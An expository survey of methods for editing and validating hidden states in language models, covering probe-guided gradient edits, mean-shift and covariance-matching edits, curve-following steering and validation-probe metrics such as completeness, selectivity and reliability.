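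A linear probe could detect the clause boundary with over 90% accuracy in every layer above the word embeddings, but the edits had the predicted effect only in the middle layers, roughly 5 to 8 of 12. Later layers may restore the boundary from other positions after an early edit, and a late edit may come after BERT has chosen the noun. Another possible explanation is that the directions did not suit the blank, because Ravfogel and colleagues had learned them from ordinary words.

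Hao and Linzen edited subject number in BERT. When they used directions learned at the subject's position, editing layers 10 to 12 had no effect, even when they edited every position. When they used directions learned at the verb's position, editing layer 12 reduced accuracy to 7.6%. A failed edit may therefore mean only that the researcher trained the probe at the wrong position.

Hao and Linzen take the small effects in earlier studies, including the one by Ravfogel and colleagues on relative clauses, as a sign that the linear directions were only a minor part of what those models used. That may be right, but the comparison is uneven. Hao and Linzen edited number itself, and outside the last layers their largest effects came from editing every position. Ravfogel and colleagues edited a different variable at a single position.

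Hao and Linzen also looked for side effects by editing words that have no grammatical number (everything except nouns and verbs). Flipping these words' representations along the number directions did not make BERT worse at predicting them. Flipping them along eight random directions increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by a factor of 53 on average. This suggests that the number directions encode little besides number. Some of the difference may come from the size of the edits, because a flip along a direction moves a state in proportion to its reading along that direction, and a word without number may have a reading close to zero on the number directions.

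### Following the gradient

If the network encodes a variable nonlinearly, there may be no fixed set of directions along which to reflect. But any probe that is a neural network has a gradient. Let p(h) be the probe's answer for the state h, and let the loss L be small when that answer matches the target value z′. Training the probe means adjusting its weights while the states stay fixed. To edit a state, the researcher freezes the weights and adjusts the state:

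h ← h − η ∇ₕL(p(h), z′)

The gradient ∇ₕL gives the change in loss for a small change in each entry of h, and η sets the step size.

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, used a single step of this kind on an LSTM, an older type of language model that reads one word at a time and carries a state forward. They had found that when the model chose the wrong verb, its state had often encoded the subject's number poorly even at the subject. So they paused the model after the subject, moved its state slightly towards the correct number with η = 0.5, and let it read on. Accuracy on verb agreement rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on natural sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on sentences filled with random words.

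The gain shows that the LSTM used the information the probe had found. It doesn't mean that the model had become better at grammar, because the edit supplied the correct number. After the edit, probes for number were also more accurate at later words, sometimes increasingly so, and even in parts of the network that the edit had not touched. The edit hardly changed the predictions for other words.

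Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, let the search run much longer and applied it to sentence structure in BERT. "The woman saw the boy and the dog [MASK] falling" has two readings. If the woman saw both of them, the verb is "were", and if "the dog" starts a new clause, it is "was". Their probes predicted how far apart two words are in the sentence's grammatical tree, and the edit changed the state until the probe's output matched the tree for one reading. The search stopped only after 5,000 steps without improvement, and there was no limit on how far the state could move. With a three-layer probe, writing the plural reading significantly raised the probability of plural verbs in layers 6 to 14, among others. Probes that predicted each word's depth in the tree could also read the structure well, but edits based on them had no consistent effect. (Researchers later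 used gradient edits on Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on moves in a board game.)

### Keeping the step small

Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, argue that an unlimited search can damage the state indiscriminately. They allow each entry to change by at most ε. The simplest edit within this limit is a single step:

ĥ = h − ε · sign(∇ₕL)

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every entry with a nonzero gradient by exactly ε, in whichever direction lowers the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, pulls back any entry that has moved more than ε from its starting value. Davies and colleagues used 40 steps of ε/10.

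They chose ε = 0.1 because smaller limits changed only a few predictions, while at 0.3 even random changes did considerable damage. A limit of 0.1 per entry allows a much larger change to the whole state. If all 768 entries move by 0.1, the state moves by 0.1 × √768, or about 2.8. The small changes also add up in the probe, because each one pushes the probe's output in the same direction.

An FGSM step uses only the sign of the gradient, so it can change other features even when a linear probe has found the target feature's direction exactly. In the earlier example, the base state was (0.4, 2.2), with number along (0.6, 0.8) and tense along (−0.8, 0.6). Moving straight along the number direction changes number from 2 to −2 and leaves tense at 1. An FGSM step lowers both entries by the same amount, which has to be 2.86 to bring number to −2. This raises tense to 1.57.

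Davies and colleagues applied FGSM to the last layer of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model. Each prompt depended on one of 14 relations between words, as in "A laser is a [MASK] which creates coherent light", where the answer must be a category that includes lasers. Editing the relevant relation should change the model's top predictions, and editing the other 13 should not. On a scale from 0 to 1, BERT scored 0.38 and RoBERTa 0.33, compared with 0.07 for a model whose predictions always change. Davies and colleagues take this as evidence that both models partly separate the relevant relation from the rest. But an edit that did nothing would score 0.93, because it would be right for 13 of the 14 relations. The models' scores imply that, on average, well over half of the top predictions changed after an edit to an irrelevant relation. Either the models draw on all these relations at once, or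 the edits changed much more than their targets.

### Changing the probe's answer is not enough

FGSM and PGD come from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong label. Editing a hidden state uses the same calculation, with the probe as the classifier. Tucker and colleagues (2021) acknowledge the resemblance but point to two differences. They look for states that change the language model's output as well as the probe's, and they move the state towards a legitimate reading of an ambiguous sentence rather than a wrong answer.

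These differences make the target reasonable, but they don't guarantee that the search reaches it. The loss depends only on the probe's output, so the search can end at any state for which the probe gives the target value, including one that later layers still process as singular. Davies and colleagues adapted their method from work on image models, where a decoder turns the edited state back into a picture that a person can inspect, but a language model provides no picture to check.

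A gradient edit has one advantage over DAS, which learns its subspace by training on the network's outputs. The gradient edit uses only the probe, so if the output changes as predicted, this can't be because the researcher fitted the edit to the output.

A negative result is much harder to interpret. In a version of BERT trained to answer questions, Tucker, Qian and Levy's edits changed the probe's output to the intended tree, but the answers changed little and inconsistently. They suggested that this model might not use sentence structure, but said they could not prove it. In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) showed how such a conclusion can be wrong. Suppose a state stores grammatical number twice, as (2, 2), and the later layers read the first copy while the probe reads the second. The edit changes only the second copy,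 giving (2, −2), so the probe's output becomes "plural" while the later layers still read "singular".

BERT's states seem to contain this kind of duplication. Tucker and colleagues split each state into two halves and estimated how much information each held about a word's depth in the tree. In the question-answering model, the first half held 2.7 units and the second 2.8, while the whole state held only 2.8. The halves therefore contained nearly the same information about depth.

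Their remedy was dropout, which blanks out a random part of the probe's input during training. A probe trained this way can't depend on one copy, so its gradient covers both, and the edit in the example would give (−2, −2). Edits made with dropout probes did change the question-answering model's answers. For "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?", the answer moved towards the interpretation that the edit had written. Dropout made the probes less accurate at predicting the tree, so the best probe for reading a variable may not be the best one for writing it.

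Even with dropout, it can be unclear why an edit has little effect. In two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, no edit shifted the predicted probabilities by more than 1%. These models may ignore sentence structure, or the probes may still have missed the encoding they use. Edits can also be too strong. When Tucker and colleagues used edits to help the question-answering model with difficult sentences, performance usually improved, but with the highest-dropout probes it fell again when the search pushed the loss very low. They suspect that the edited states no longer resembled natural ones.

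A probe may also rely on a variable that tends to occur with the target. In ordinary text, the noun just before a verb often has the same grammatical number as the subject. A probe trained on such text can often predict the subject's number from that noun's, and an edit based on the probe would then change the noun's number as well as, or instead of, the subject's. Canby and colleagues therefore use sentences in which the two numbers vary independently to train the probes that check their edits.

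## How can an edited state be made to resemble a natural one?

A few thousand labelled states show where each class lies and how widely it spreads, as well as the boundary between the two classes. An edit can use this information to move, for example, singular states into the region that plural states occupy, so that a probe has trouble telling the edited states from natural plural ones. The simplest such edit matches only the averages of the two classes.

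### What a linear probe can tell apart

The theorem behind these edits comes from *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), which is mainly about removing variables. It states that no linear classifier can recover a variable if and only if all the variable's classes have the same mean state. Recovering the variable means achieving a lower loss than a classifier that gives the same answer for every state. The theorem holds for convex losses, including cross-entropy, the usual loss for training probes. A loss is convex if the loss on the average of several predictions is never higher than the average of their losses.

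The proof replaces every state with the mean of its class. A linear classifier's output for the mean state equals the mean of its outputs for the individual states, so the replacement can't raise the expected loss, because the loss is convex. If the class means are equal, the replacement turns all the states into the same vector, and the classifier gives the same answer for all of them. Its original loss therefore can't have been lower than that of the best constant answer. Conversely, if the means differ, a classifier can get a lower cross-entropy than the best constant answer by adding a small weight on the direction that separates the means.

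The theorem does not cover accuracy. Suppose 90% of singular states have a reading of 1 and the rest have −9, while 90% of plural states have a reading of −1 and the rest have 9. Both means are zero, yet a threshold at zero classifies 90% of the states correctly. Training with cross-entropy would not produce this threshold, because the few errors are large enough to outweigh the gains.

### The smallest edit that matches the means

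One way to make singular states resemble natural plural ones is to edit them so that the two groups have the same mean. Many edits do this. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) looked for the smallest affine one, which turns a state h into ĥ = Wh + b. They measured size by the average squared distance between h and ĥ. The edit changes the source class (here singular) and leaves the target class (plural) alone.

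Let μ_s be the mean of the source class and μ_t the mean of the target class. The edited states can have mean μ_t only if the average displacement is μ_t − μ_s. The average squared displacement is the squared length of this average plus the variance of the individual displacements around it. The first term is fixed, and the second is zero if every state moves by the same vector. The smallest edit is therefore

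ĥ = h + (μ_t − μ_s)

Singh and colleagues prove this for affine edits using Lagrange multipliers. The shorter argument above also applies to nonlinear edits, so they can't match the means with a smaller change either.

The vector μ_t − μ_s is also common in activation steering, but here it moves only source states, so it can't push a state that is already plural too far. This requires classifying each state first. When Singh and colleagues edited gender, they used a small neural network that classified 96.8% of states correctly. For generating text, they found that assigning each state to the class with the nearer mean worked better.

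### Matching the spread as well

After a mean shift, the edited states still have the spread of the source class. Suppose singular states have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 along some direction, while plural states have a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 2. The shift subtracts 4 from every singular state, so the edited states centre on −2 but lie closer together than real plural states. A nonlinear probe could use this difference to tell the two groups apart.

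Singh and colleagues therefore add the requirement that the covariances match. A covariance matrix records how much the states vary in each direction and which entries vary together. The smallest affine edit that matches both the means and the covariances is MiMiC (Minimally Modified Counterfactuals):

ĥ = μ_t + W(h − μ_s)

W = Σ_s^(−1/2) (Σ_s^(1/2) Σ_t Σ_s^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_s^(−1/2)

where Σ_s and Σ_t are the covariance matrices of the source and target classes. W stretches the source class in some directions and compresses it in others until its covariance equals Σ_t. In one dimension, W is just the target's standard deviation divided by the source's, which is 2 in the example:

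| Original state | After the mean shift | After MiMiC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −4 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 |

A state that was one standard deviation above the singular mean is now one standard deviation above the plural mean. The average squared displacement is 17, compared with 16 for the mean shift, so matching the spread requires little extra movement in this case.

The same formula appears in optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the least total effort. Knott and Smith showed in 1984 that it gives the best map when effort is squared distance and both distributions are Gaussian (bell-shaped). In that case, MiMiC makes the distribution of the edited class identical to that of the target class. For other shapes, it matches only the means and covariances. It also needs plenty of data, because the covariance matrix of a state with 768 entries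 has nearly 300,000 different numbers to estimate.

### Gender bias and toxic text

Singh and colleagues tested the two edits on short biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. They edited the states of male biographies to look female and then trained a linear classifier to predict the profession. They measured how much the classifier's success in recognising members of a profession differed between men and women, and combined these gaps across professions (as a root mean square). The gaps and accuracies below are percentages:

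| Model | Gap, unedited | Gap after mean shift | Gap after MiMiC | Accuracy, unedited | Accuracy after MiMiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 15.5 | 14.1 | 9.3 | 79.9 | 78.5 |
| GPT-2 | 16.8 | 9.4 | 7.0 | 67.6 | 66.0 |
| Llama2-7b | 14.3 | 13.9 | 8.5 | 78.6 | 78.3 |

The mean shift barely helped in BERT and Llama2, even though the profession classifier is linear and the overall means were equal. The gap is measured between men and women within the same profession, but the edit had matched the means only across all biographies, so male and female nurses could still have different mean states. MiMiC does not match means within professions either, so its advantage is an empirical finding that the theorem doesn't explain.

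MiMiC also broke up clusters of biographies of the same gender. The average squared distance between the states of two groups depends only on the groups' means and covariances, so after MiMiC, states are on average as far from their own class as from the other. This does not guarantee that close neighbours are mixed by gender, but about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender label, as expected by chance in a dataset that is 52% male.

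In the second application, GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, continued 10,000 non-toxic prompts. Singh and colleagues edited the last hidden state at each step whenever it was closer to the mean for toxic comments than to the mean for non-toxic ones. An automatic scorer classified 25% of the unedited model's continuations as toxic, compared with 16% after the mean shift and 9% after MiMiC. The text also became less fluent, with perplexity rising from 24.7 to 28.0 after the mean shift and 30.7 after MiMiC. The best specialised method in the comparison reduced toxicity to 2% with a perplexity of 27.2, but such methods need extra training or gradient calculations during generation. Singh and colleagues suspect that their edits worked less well because they fitted them to the last tokens of complete sentences but applied them at every token.

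### The right class but the wrong individual

These results concern groups of states. A counterfactual edit is harder because it must turn the state for one particular sentence into the state that sentence would have had with a plural subject. An edit can match the two classes perfectly and still produce the wrong state for an individual sentence.

Suppose that the first coordinate encodes number and the second encodes tense, but that the network reverses the tense coordinate for plural subjects:

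| | Past | Non-past |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Plural | (−2, −1) | (−2, 1) |

If both tenses are equally common, the singular and plural means are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and the mean shift adds (−4, 0). This moves the singular past state (2, 1) to (−2, 1), the plural non-past state. The edited singular states coincide with the natural plural ones, so no probe for number could tell them apart, but every edited state has the wrong tense. Matching the covariances doesn't help, because the two classes already have the same covariance.

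The correct edit would produce the same set of states but pair them differently and move each one further. Optimal transport specifies only the starting and ending distributions, and Singh and colleagues' definition allows any pairing between them. The method picks the pairing with the lowest total squared distance, which assumes that a state's natural counterpart is nearby. That assumption is plausible but can be wrong.

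The one-dimensional example has the same ambiguity. The map ĥ = −2 − 2(h − 2) gives the edited states the same mean and standard deviation as MiMiC, but it sends h = 3 to −4 instead of 0. If a state far from the plural side represents an especially clear singular, one might expect its counterpart to be an especially clear plural, such as −4. MiMiC instead maps h = 3 to 0, one of the least clear plurals, because that requires less movement.

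A more common problem is correlation between variables. Singh and colleagues edited the dialect of tweets from Standard American English to African-American English and then predicted whether their sentiment was positive. When sentiment was unrelated to dialect, the edit reduced accuracy only from 75.9% to 75.1%. When 95% of the African-American English tweets were positive and 95% of the Standard American English tweets were negative, accuracy after the edit was 63.5%. Some of this loss may be harmless, since a classifier could have used dialect to predict sentiment before the edit. But the difference between the dialects' means now also contains most of the difference between positive and negative sentiment. If sentiment were a coordinate with values of 1 and −1, the dialect means would be 0.9 and −0.9, and the edit would add 1.8 to every Standard American English tweet. A negative tweet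 would move from −1 to 0.8, close to the positive value of 1. Fitting the edit separately for positive and negative tweets could avoid this particular error, but it requires sentiment labels.

### Classes made of several groups

A single mean and covariance may also describe a class poorly. Suppose that half of the source states lie near 0 and half near 10, while half of the target states lie near 2 and half near 18. The means are 5 and 10, so a mean shift adds 5 and moves the two source groups to 5 and 15, where there are no target states. MiMiC's stretching moves them to 2 and 18, as desired, but it can't match the groups in general when there are more than two.

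Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (CHaRS), give each group its own shift. The procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the source states into K clusters with centres a₁, a₂ and so on, and the target states into K clusters with centres b₁, b₂ and so on. The inputs don't have to come in pairs.
2. Match source clusters to target clusters so that the total squared distance between matched centres is small. An additional term makes the matching soft, so that one cluster can be split among several. The entry Pᵢⱼ says how much of source cluster i goes to target cluster j.
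3. For a new state h, take a weighted average of the shifts bⱼ − aᵢ. The weight of each shift is proportional to Pᵢⱼ exp(−|h − aᵢ|²/2σ²), so it is largest for source clusters near h.
4. Add this average to h, multiplied by a chosen strength.

The edit therefore changes gradually as h moves from one cluster to another. With K = 1, the edit is the mean shift. CHaRS assumes that matched clusters have the same covariance, because estimating the covariance of every cluster reliably would need too much data. Abdullaev and colleagues also tried giving each cluster its own variance in every coordinate, but this did not improve the results.

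They compared CHaRS with Linear-AcT, which learns a single affine map, on 1,000 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. Both methods edited the layers in sequence, fitting each edit after applying the earlier ones. A classifier judged the following percentages of continuations to be toxic:

| Model | Unedited | Linear-AcT | CHaRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 2.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 4.8 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
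| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

The differences are clear for Llama and Qwen but close to the margin of error for Gemma. CHaRS also did slightly more damage to the models' other abilities. Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 9.17 to 9.85 with CHaRS and to 9.32 with Linear-AcT. Gemma's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 53.0% to 50.7% with CHaRS and to 51.8% with Linear-AcT. CHaRS thus changed the target behaviour more, but these results don't show that it was more selective.

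An experiment with the image generator FLUX.1 illustrates the issue of selectivity. The edit was meant to change an image's style while preserving its content. In pairwise comparisons by 44 people, CHaRS won 54% of the time for matching a cyberpunk style, 79% for matching a sketch style, and about 60% for keeping the content. But when Abdullaev and colleagues applied the cyberpunk edit to a picture of a man in front of some horses, the horses became cars. They regard this as preserving the meaning, since both are means of transport. However, a counterfactual edit of style should have kept the horses, even if cars are typical of cyberpunk pictures.

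### Following a curve

When a variable's values have a natural order, their class means can lie along a curve. In Llama 3.1 8B, the mean states for the seven days of the week form a ring. On a perfect ring of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday would be 0.22 from the centre, so it would be about equally far from all seven days. An edit that stopped halfway along this line would not produce a day between Monday and Thursday.

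In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared the straight line with a path along the ring. For questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", they reduced the model's states at layer 28 to their 64 main directions of variation and averaged them by correct answer. They then fitted a smooth curve, a cubic spline, through the averages. Finally, they replaced the model's state with one of 50 points along either path and recorded the output probabilities.

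Along the spline, the most likely answer moved through the days in order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and near the middle, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day. Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted a curve to the model's ordinary output probabilities and measured how far the edited outputs were from it, on average over the path:

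| Task | Straight line | Spline |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The spline's outputs were closer to natural ones by a factor of 2.8 on average. A search in the opposite direction, from a chosen sequence of natural outputs to states that would produce it, supported the result without using the spline. The states found this way followed the spline better than a straight line did (an R² of 0.77 compared with 0.42 for weekdays), although the R² for ages was only 0.47.

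These results have limited bearing on setting a variable, because both paths start and end at the same class means. An edit that goes all the way from Monday to Thursday gives the same state on either path. The curve matters for partial edits and for values between the known ones. Every point on the spline is also an average or lies between averages, so replacing a state with one discards whatever was specific to the prompt, at least within the 64 dimensions.

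Wurgaft and colleagues did test a second variable in one setting. They assigned arbitrary words to a 5 × 5 grid, gave the model random walks between neighbouring words until its states reflected the grid, and then fitted a curved surface instead of a curve. Moving along one axis of this surface changed the row while mostly preserving the column, and moving along the other did the reverse. Straight-line edits jumped between the endpoints here too. This suggests that a fitted surface can keep a second variable constant if the surface includes that variable.

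*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example of a side effect. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B a series of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely resembled that distribution. Its states therefore encoded the distribution's mean and standard deviation, and the researchers could read both from the output.

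In one experiment, researchers edited states for a distribution with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, aiming to change the mean to 500. A straight-line edit, which added half the difference between the class means for 300 and 700, moved the output's mean to about 500 but made the distribution much wider. Moving the states along a spline through the class means for 300, 350 and so on kept the standard deviation close to 100. The straight-line edit may have widened the distribution by blending two predictions. An equal mixture of distributions centred on 300 and 700, each with a standard deviation of 100, would have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of about 224.

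Such a wide prediction may be natural. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the numbers in the prompt from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the unedited model also made wide predictions for a while, and it took about 300 tokens to settle. The straight-line edit may therefore have produced a state like the model's ordinary uncertainty. It would still be a bad edit, because the standard deviation was supposed to stay at 100.

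Moving along a single probe direction, the difference between the probes for 300 and 700, also took the outputs away from the intended family of distributions. Combining probes for many values and following the gradual change from one to the next kept the standard deviation roughly constant, but only for means between 300 and 500.

A network can also learn a curved path for an edit from the model's output. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, trained a network that moves a state in three steps, each depending on where the previous one ended. On a scale from 0 to 2 that combines the presence of a requested concept with fluency and instruction following, it scored 1.015 on new concepts in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.837 for a one-step version. The network was trained to make the model produce text that expresses the concept, so the result is evidence about steering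 but doesn't show whether the edit preserves other encoded variables.

### Pulling an edited state back

All these methods assume a shape for the natural states, such as a Gaussian, a set of clusters or a smooth curve. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a diffusion model on one billion states from the middle layer of a Llama model. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from examples. This one can turn random noise into a plausible state, in the same way that image generators turn it into a picture.

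To correct an edited state ĥ, they first rescale its entries to the usual mean and variance and then mix it with random noise ε:

z = (1 − t)ĥ + tε

With t = 0.5, half of the mixture is noise. The diffusion model removes the noise in 20 small steps, and the language model continues from the result. The noise is meant to hide the unnatural details of the edited state but leave its main content recognisable, so that the diffusion model fills in more typical details. At t = 0 there would be no correction, and at t = 1 the result would be a random natural state unrelated to the edit.

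Luo and colleagues applied the correction after adding a straight-line steering vector. They tested 500 random SAE directions, several personality traits, and positive sentiment. In each case, the correction let the model express the concept more strongly at the same level of fluency, as judged by another language model. It was most useful when the steering vector was at least as long as a typical state. For Llama 1B, they trained diffusion models with between 0.5 and 3.3 billion parameters, and more training computation gave better steering. Even the largest did not reproduce the natural distribution perfectly, since its samples were 0.53 from real states on a measure of the distance between two sets, compared with 0.22 between two sets of real states.

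The correction uses no information about which variable the researcher edited or which ones should stay the same, so the diffusion model might replace a rare but correct combination of values with a more common one. The noise can also erase correct details. When Luo and colleagues added noise to unedited states from Llama 8B and then removed it, the language model's loss rose by 0.05, even though those states needed no correction. This was still much less than the increase of 0.20 for states reconstructed by an SAE. Luo and colleagues suggest that giving the diffusion model the clean state as an additional input could help preserve information.

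## How can one check what the edited state encodes?

A change in the guiding probe's answer is only weak evidence that an edit worked. Canby and colleagues therefore check edits with validation probes, classifiers that play no part in making the edit. One predicts the variable that the edit should change, and another predicts a variable that it should leave alone. Comparing their outputs before and after the edit shows how well it met each requirement. This check doesn't require running the language model's later layers, so those layers can't mask or correct an error in the edit.

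### Training the validation probes

Canby and colleagues drew sentences from a set of more than a million Wikipedia sentences and asked the model to predict a missing verb. The target variable is the grammatical number of the subject. The variable to protect is the number of the noun just before the blank when that noun is not the subject, such as "keys" in "The boy with the keys [MASK] the door". They used 40% of the sentences to train the probes that guide the edits, another 40% to train the validation probes, and 20% to test the edits.

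The two probes must be trained on separate data because every probe picks up some accidental patterns from its training sentences. If both learned from the same sentences, an edit that exploited such a pattern could change both probes' predictions without changing anything the network uses.

The subject's number is correlated with the nearby noun's number throughout the data, so splitting the data does not remove the correlation. In test sentences with a second noun before the blank, that noun is plural about 14% of the time when the subject is singular and 29% of the time when the subject is plural. If a validation probe for the nearby noun's number relied on this correlation, a perfect edit of the subject's number would seem to change the noun's number too. Canby and colleagues therefore trained the validation probes on the largest random subset of sentences in which the two numbers are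 statistically independent.

To test concept erasure, researchers typically train a new probe on the edited states to see whether any information remains, and this probe can learn to use faint traces of the old value. Validation probes, by contrast, are trained only on natural states. Canby and colleagues argue that this makes them better suited to checking edits, because the language model's weights are frozen and it can't learn to use such traces either.

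### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

A validation probe gives a probability to each value of a variable. Canby and colleagues compare two sets of probabilities, p and q, using the total variation distance:

δ(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

This is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. For a counterfactual edit, the goal is a probability of 1 for the intended value, and

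completeness = 1 − δ(after, goal)

which is simply the probability that the probe gives to the intended value. If the variable has more than two values, they average over every new value that the edit could write.

For a removal, the goal is an equal probability for each of the k values:

completeness = 1 − k/(k − 1) × δ(after, equal)

The factor k/(k − 1) makes the lowest possible score 0. With two values, a probe that assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 is 0.2 away from equal probabilities, so the completeness is 0.6. Canby and colleagues chose equal probabilities as the goal because a model with no information about number should favour neither value. But about 70% of subjects in the data are singular, so a probe might well assign 0.7 to singular when the state contains no evidence either way, and a perfect removal would then score only 0.6.

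Selectivity compares the probe's output for a protected variable before and after the edit:

selectivity = 1 − δ(after, before)/m

Here m is the largest change that was possible, which is 1 minus the smallest of the original probabilities. With several protected variables, one takes the average. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

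Suppose an edit is meant to make the subject plural, and the validation probe then assigns plural a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. For the nearby noun, the probe assigned probabilities of 0.8 to singular and 0.2 to plural before the edit, and 0.6 and 0.4 after it. The distance between these two distributions is 0.2 and the largest possible change was 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. Reliability, the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, is 0.82.

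Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low whenever either score is low. An edit that does nothing has a selectivity of 1 but might have a completeness of 0.03. Its reliability would then be 0.06, while the ordinary average would be about 0.5.

"Selectivity" here refers to the side effects of an edit, but it has another meaning in the literature on probes. John Hewitt and Percy Liang, who introduced control tasks in 2019, used it for the gap between a probe's accuracy on real labels and its accuracy on random ones, which indicates how far the probe's accuracy depends on memorising. A probe with 97% accuracy on grammatical number and 70% on random labels would have a selectivity of 27 percentage points.

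### Six methods in five models

Canby and colleagues compared two linear removals (INLP and RLACE), one linear counterfactual edit (AlterRep) and three gradient edits (FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack). RLACE optimizes a projection against a classifier trained to recover the variable, and AutoAttack combines several adversarial attacks.

Each method has a setting for its strength. For the gradient edits it is ε, the most that any entry may change, and they tried 29 values from 0.005 to 5. For the removals it is the number of directions removed, up to 40, and for AlterRep it is α. Stronger settings generally made the edits more complete and less selective. The table gives the reliability of each method in the final layer at its best setting:

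| Method | BERT | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| RLACE | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.63 | not tested | not tested |
| AlterRep | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| FGSM | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| PGD | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.94 | not tested | not tested |
| AutoAttack | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.94 | not tested | not tested |

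The gradient edits were the most reliable in every model except BERT, and this held in earlier layers too. In BERT, AlterRep was ahead only in layers 10 to 12. In the version published in December 2025, Canby and colleagues conclude that nonlinear interventions are "almost always more reliable than linear interventions".

A preprint from February 2025 had concluded that linear methods were more reliable in later layers, and that removals were far less reliable than counterfactual edits. It covered only BERT. The results for BERT stayed the same in the later version, and the conclusions changed because the other four models behaved differently. In all three Pythia models, INLP was even slightly or clearly more reliable than AlterRep, and the published abstract no longer mentions the gap between removals and edits. The preprint breaks down the scores for BERT's final layer:

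| Method | Best setting | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | α = 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | ε = 0.112 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | ε = 0.112 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | ε = 0.112 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | 8 directions | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | 33 directions | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The validation probe gave the intended value a probability of only 0.73 after PGD, compared with 0.89 after FGSM. PGD takes 40 small steps where FGSM takes a single large one, so it should be better at changing the answer of the probe that guides it. Perhaps the longer search found changes more specific to that probe. If so, scoring PGD with the guiding probe would have hidden the problem.

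Canby and colleagues suggest that gradient edits do better because networks encode number nonlinearly, especially in the middle layers. Consistent with this, the linear methods were much more reliable in Pythia-160M's first and last layers than in between. But INLP and AlterRep became much less reliable in GPT-2's last layer, where this explanation implies they should improve.

The measure might also favour gradient edits, because the guiding probes and the validation probes in the main results were both small neural networks. Canby and colleagues therefore repeated the tests in BERT and Pythia-160M with linear validation probes. The ranking of the methods was nearly the same, although AlterRep's lead in BERT's last layers shrank. This makes a bias towards nonlinear methods less likely. All these probes might still share some weakness, since they were trained on the same kind of sentences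 and the same labels, and a change that misleads one classifier can mislead another.

### How a poor edit can score well

Selectivity covers only the variables someone chose to check. Here that was one variable, and about 83% of the sentences can't be used to test whether an edit preserves it, because they have no second noun before the blank. An edit could erase the sentence's tense or topic without lowering selectivity.

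Even the one protected variable gives weak protection, because the noun before the blank is singular in 81.5% of the sentences. An edit could replace every original state with the state from one fixed sentence, such as "The girls near the window [MASK] the door". The subject would then always be plural, so completeness would be close to 1. The noun before the blank would always be singular, which is correct for that same 81.5%, so selectivity would be about 0.82. Reliability would be 0.90, higher than any of the six methods achieved in BERT, even though the edit discards everything specific to the original sentence.

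By this standard, the gradient edits did badly in BERT. Their selectivity of 0.37 to 0.40 means they disturbed the nearby noun's number more than replacing the whole state would have. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, gradient edits had reliabilities of 0.92 to 0.98, higher than the fixed sentence can reach. Calculating selectivity separately for singular and plural nouns and averaging the two would be a simple improvement. The fixed sentence would then have a selectivity of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.67.

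Completeness has a different weakness, because an edit can score higher by going too far. In the two-dimensional example with singular at +2 and plural at −2, suppose a linear probe gives plural a probability of sigmoid(−x), where x is the first coordinate. A natural plural state scores 0.88, while a state at −6, three times as far out as any natural one, scores 0.998. The probe was not trained on states that far out, so the second score is an extrapolation.

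Something similar may have happened with AlterRep. Canby and colleagues report that a validation probe for the subject's number classified 97.3% of unedited final-layer states correctly. The probability it assigned to the correct value, singular or plural, therefore averaged less than 0.99 on natural states, because it was below 0.5 for each of the 2.7% that the probe got wrong. AlterRep's completeness in BERT was 1.0000, so the probe probably classified the edited states with higher probability than it does natural ones.

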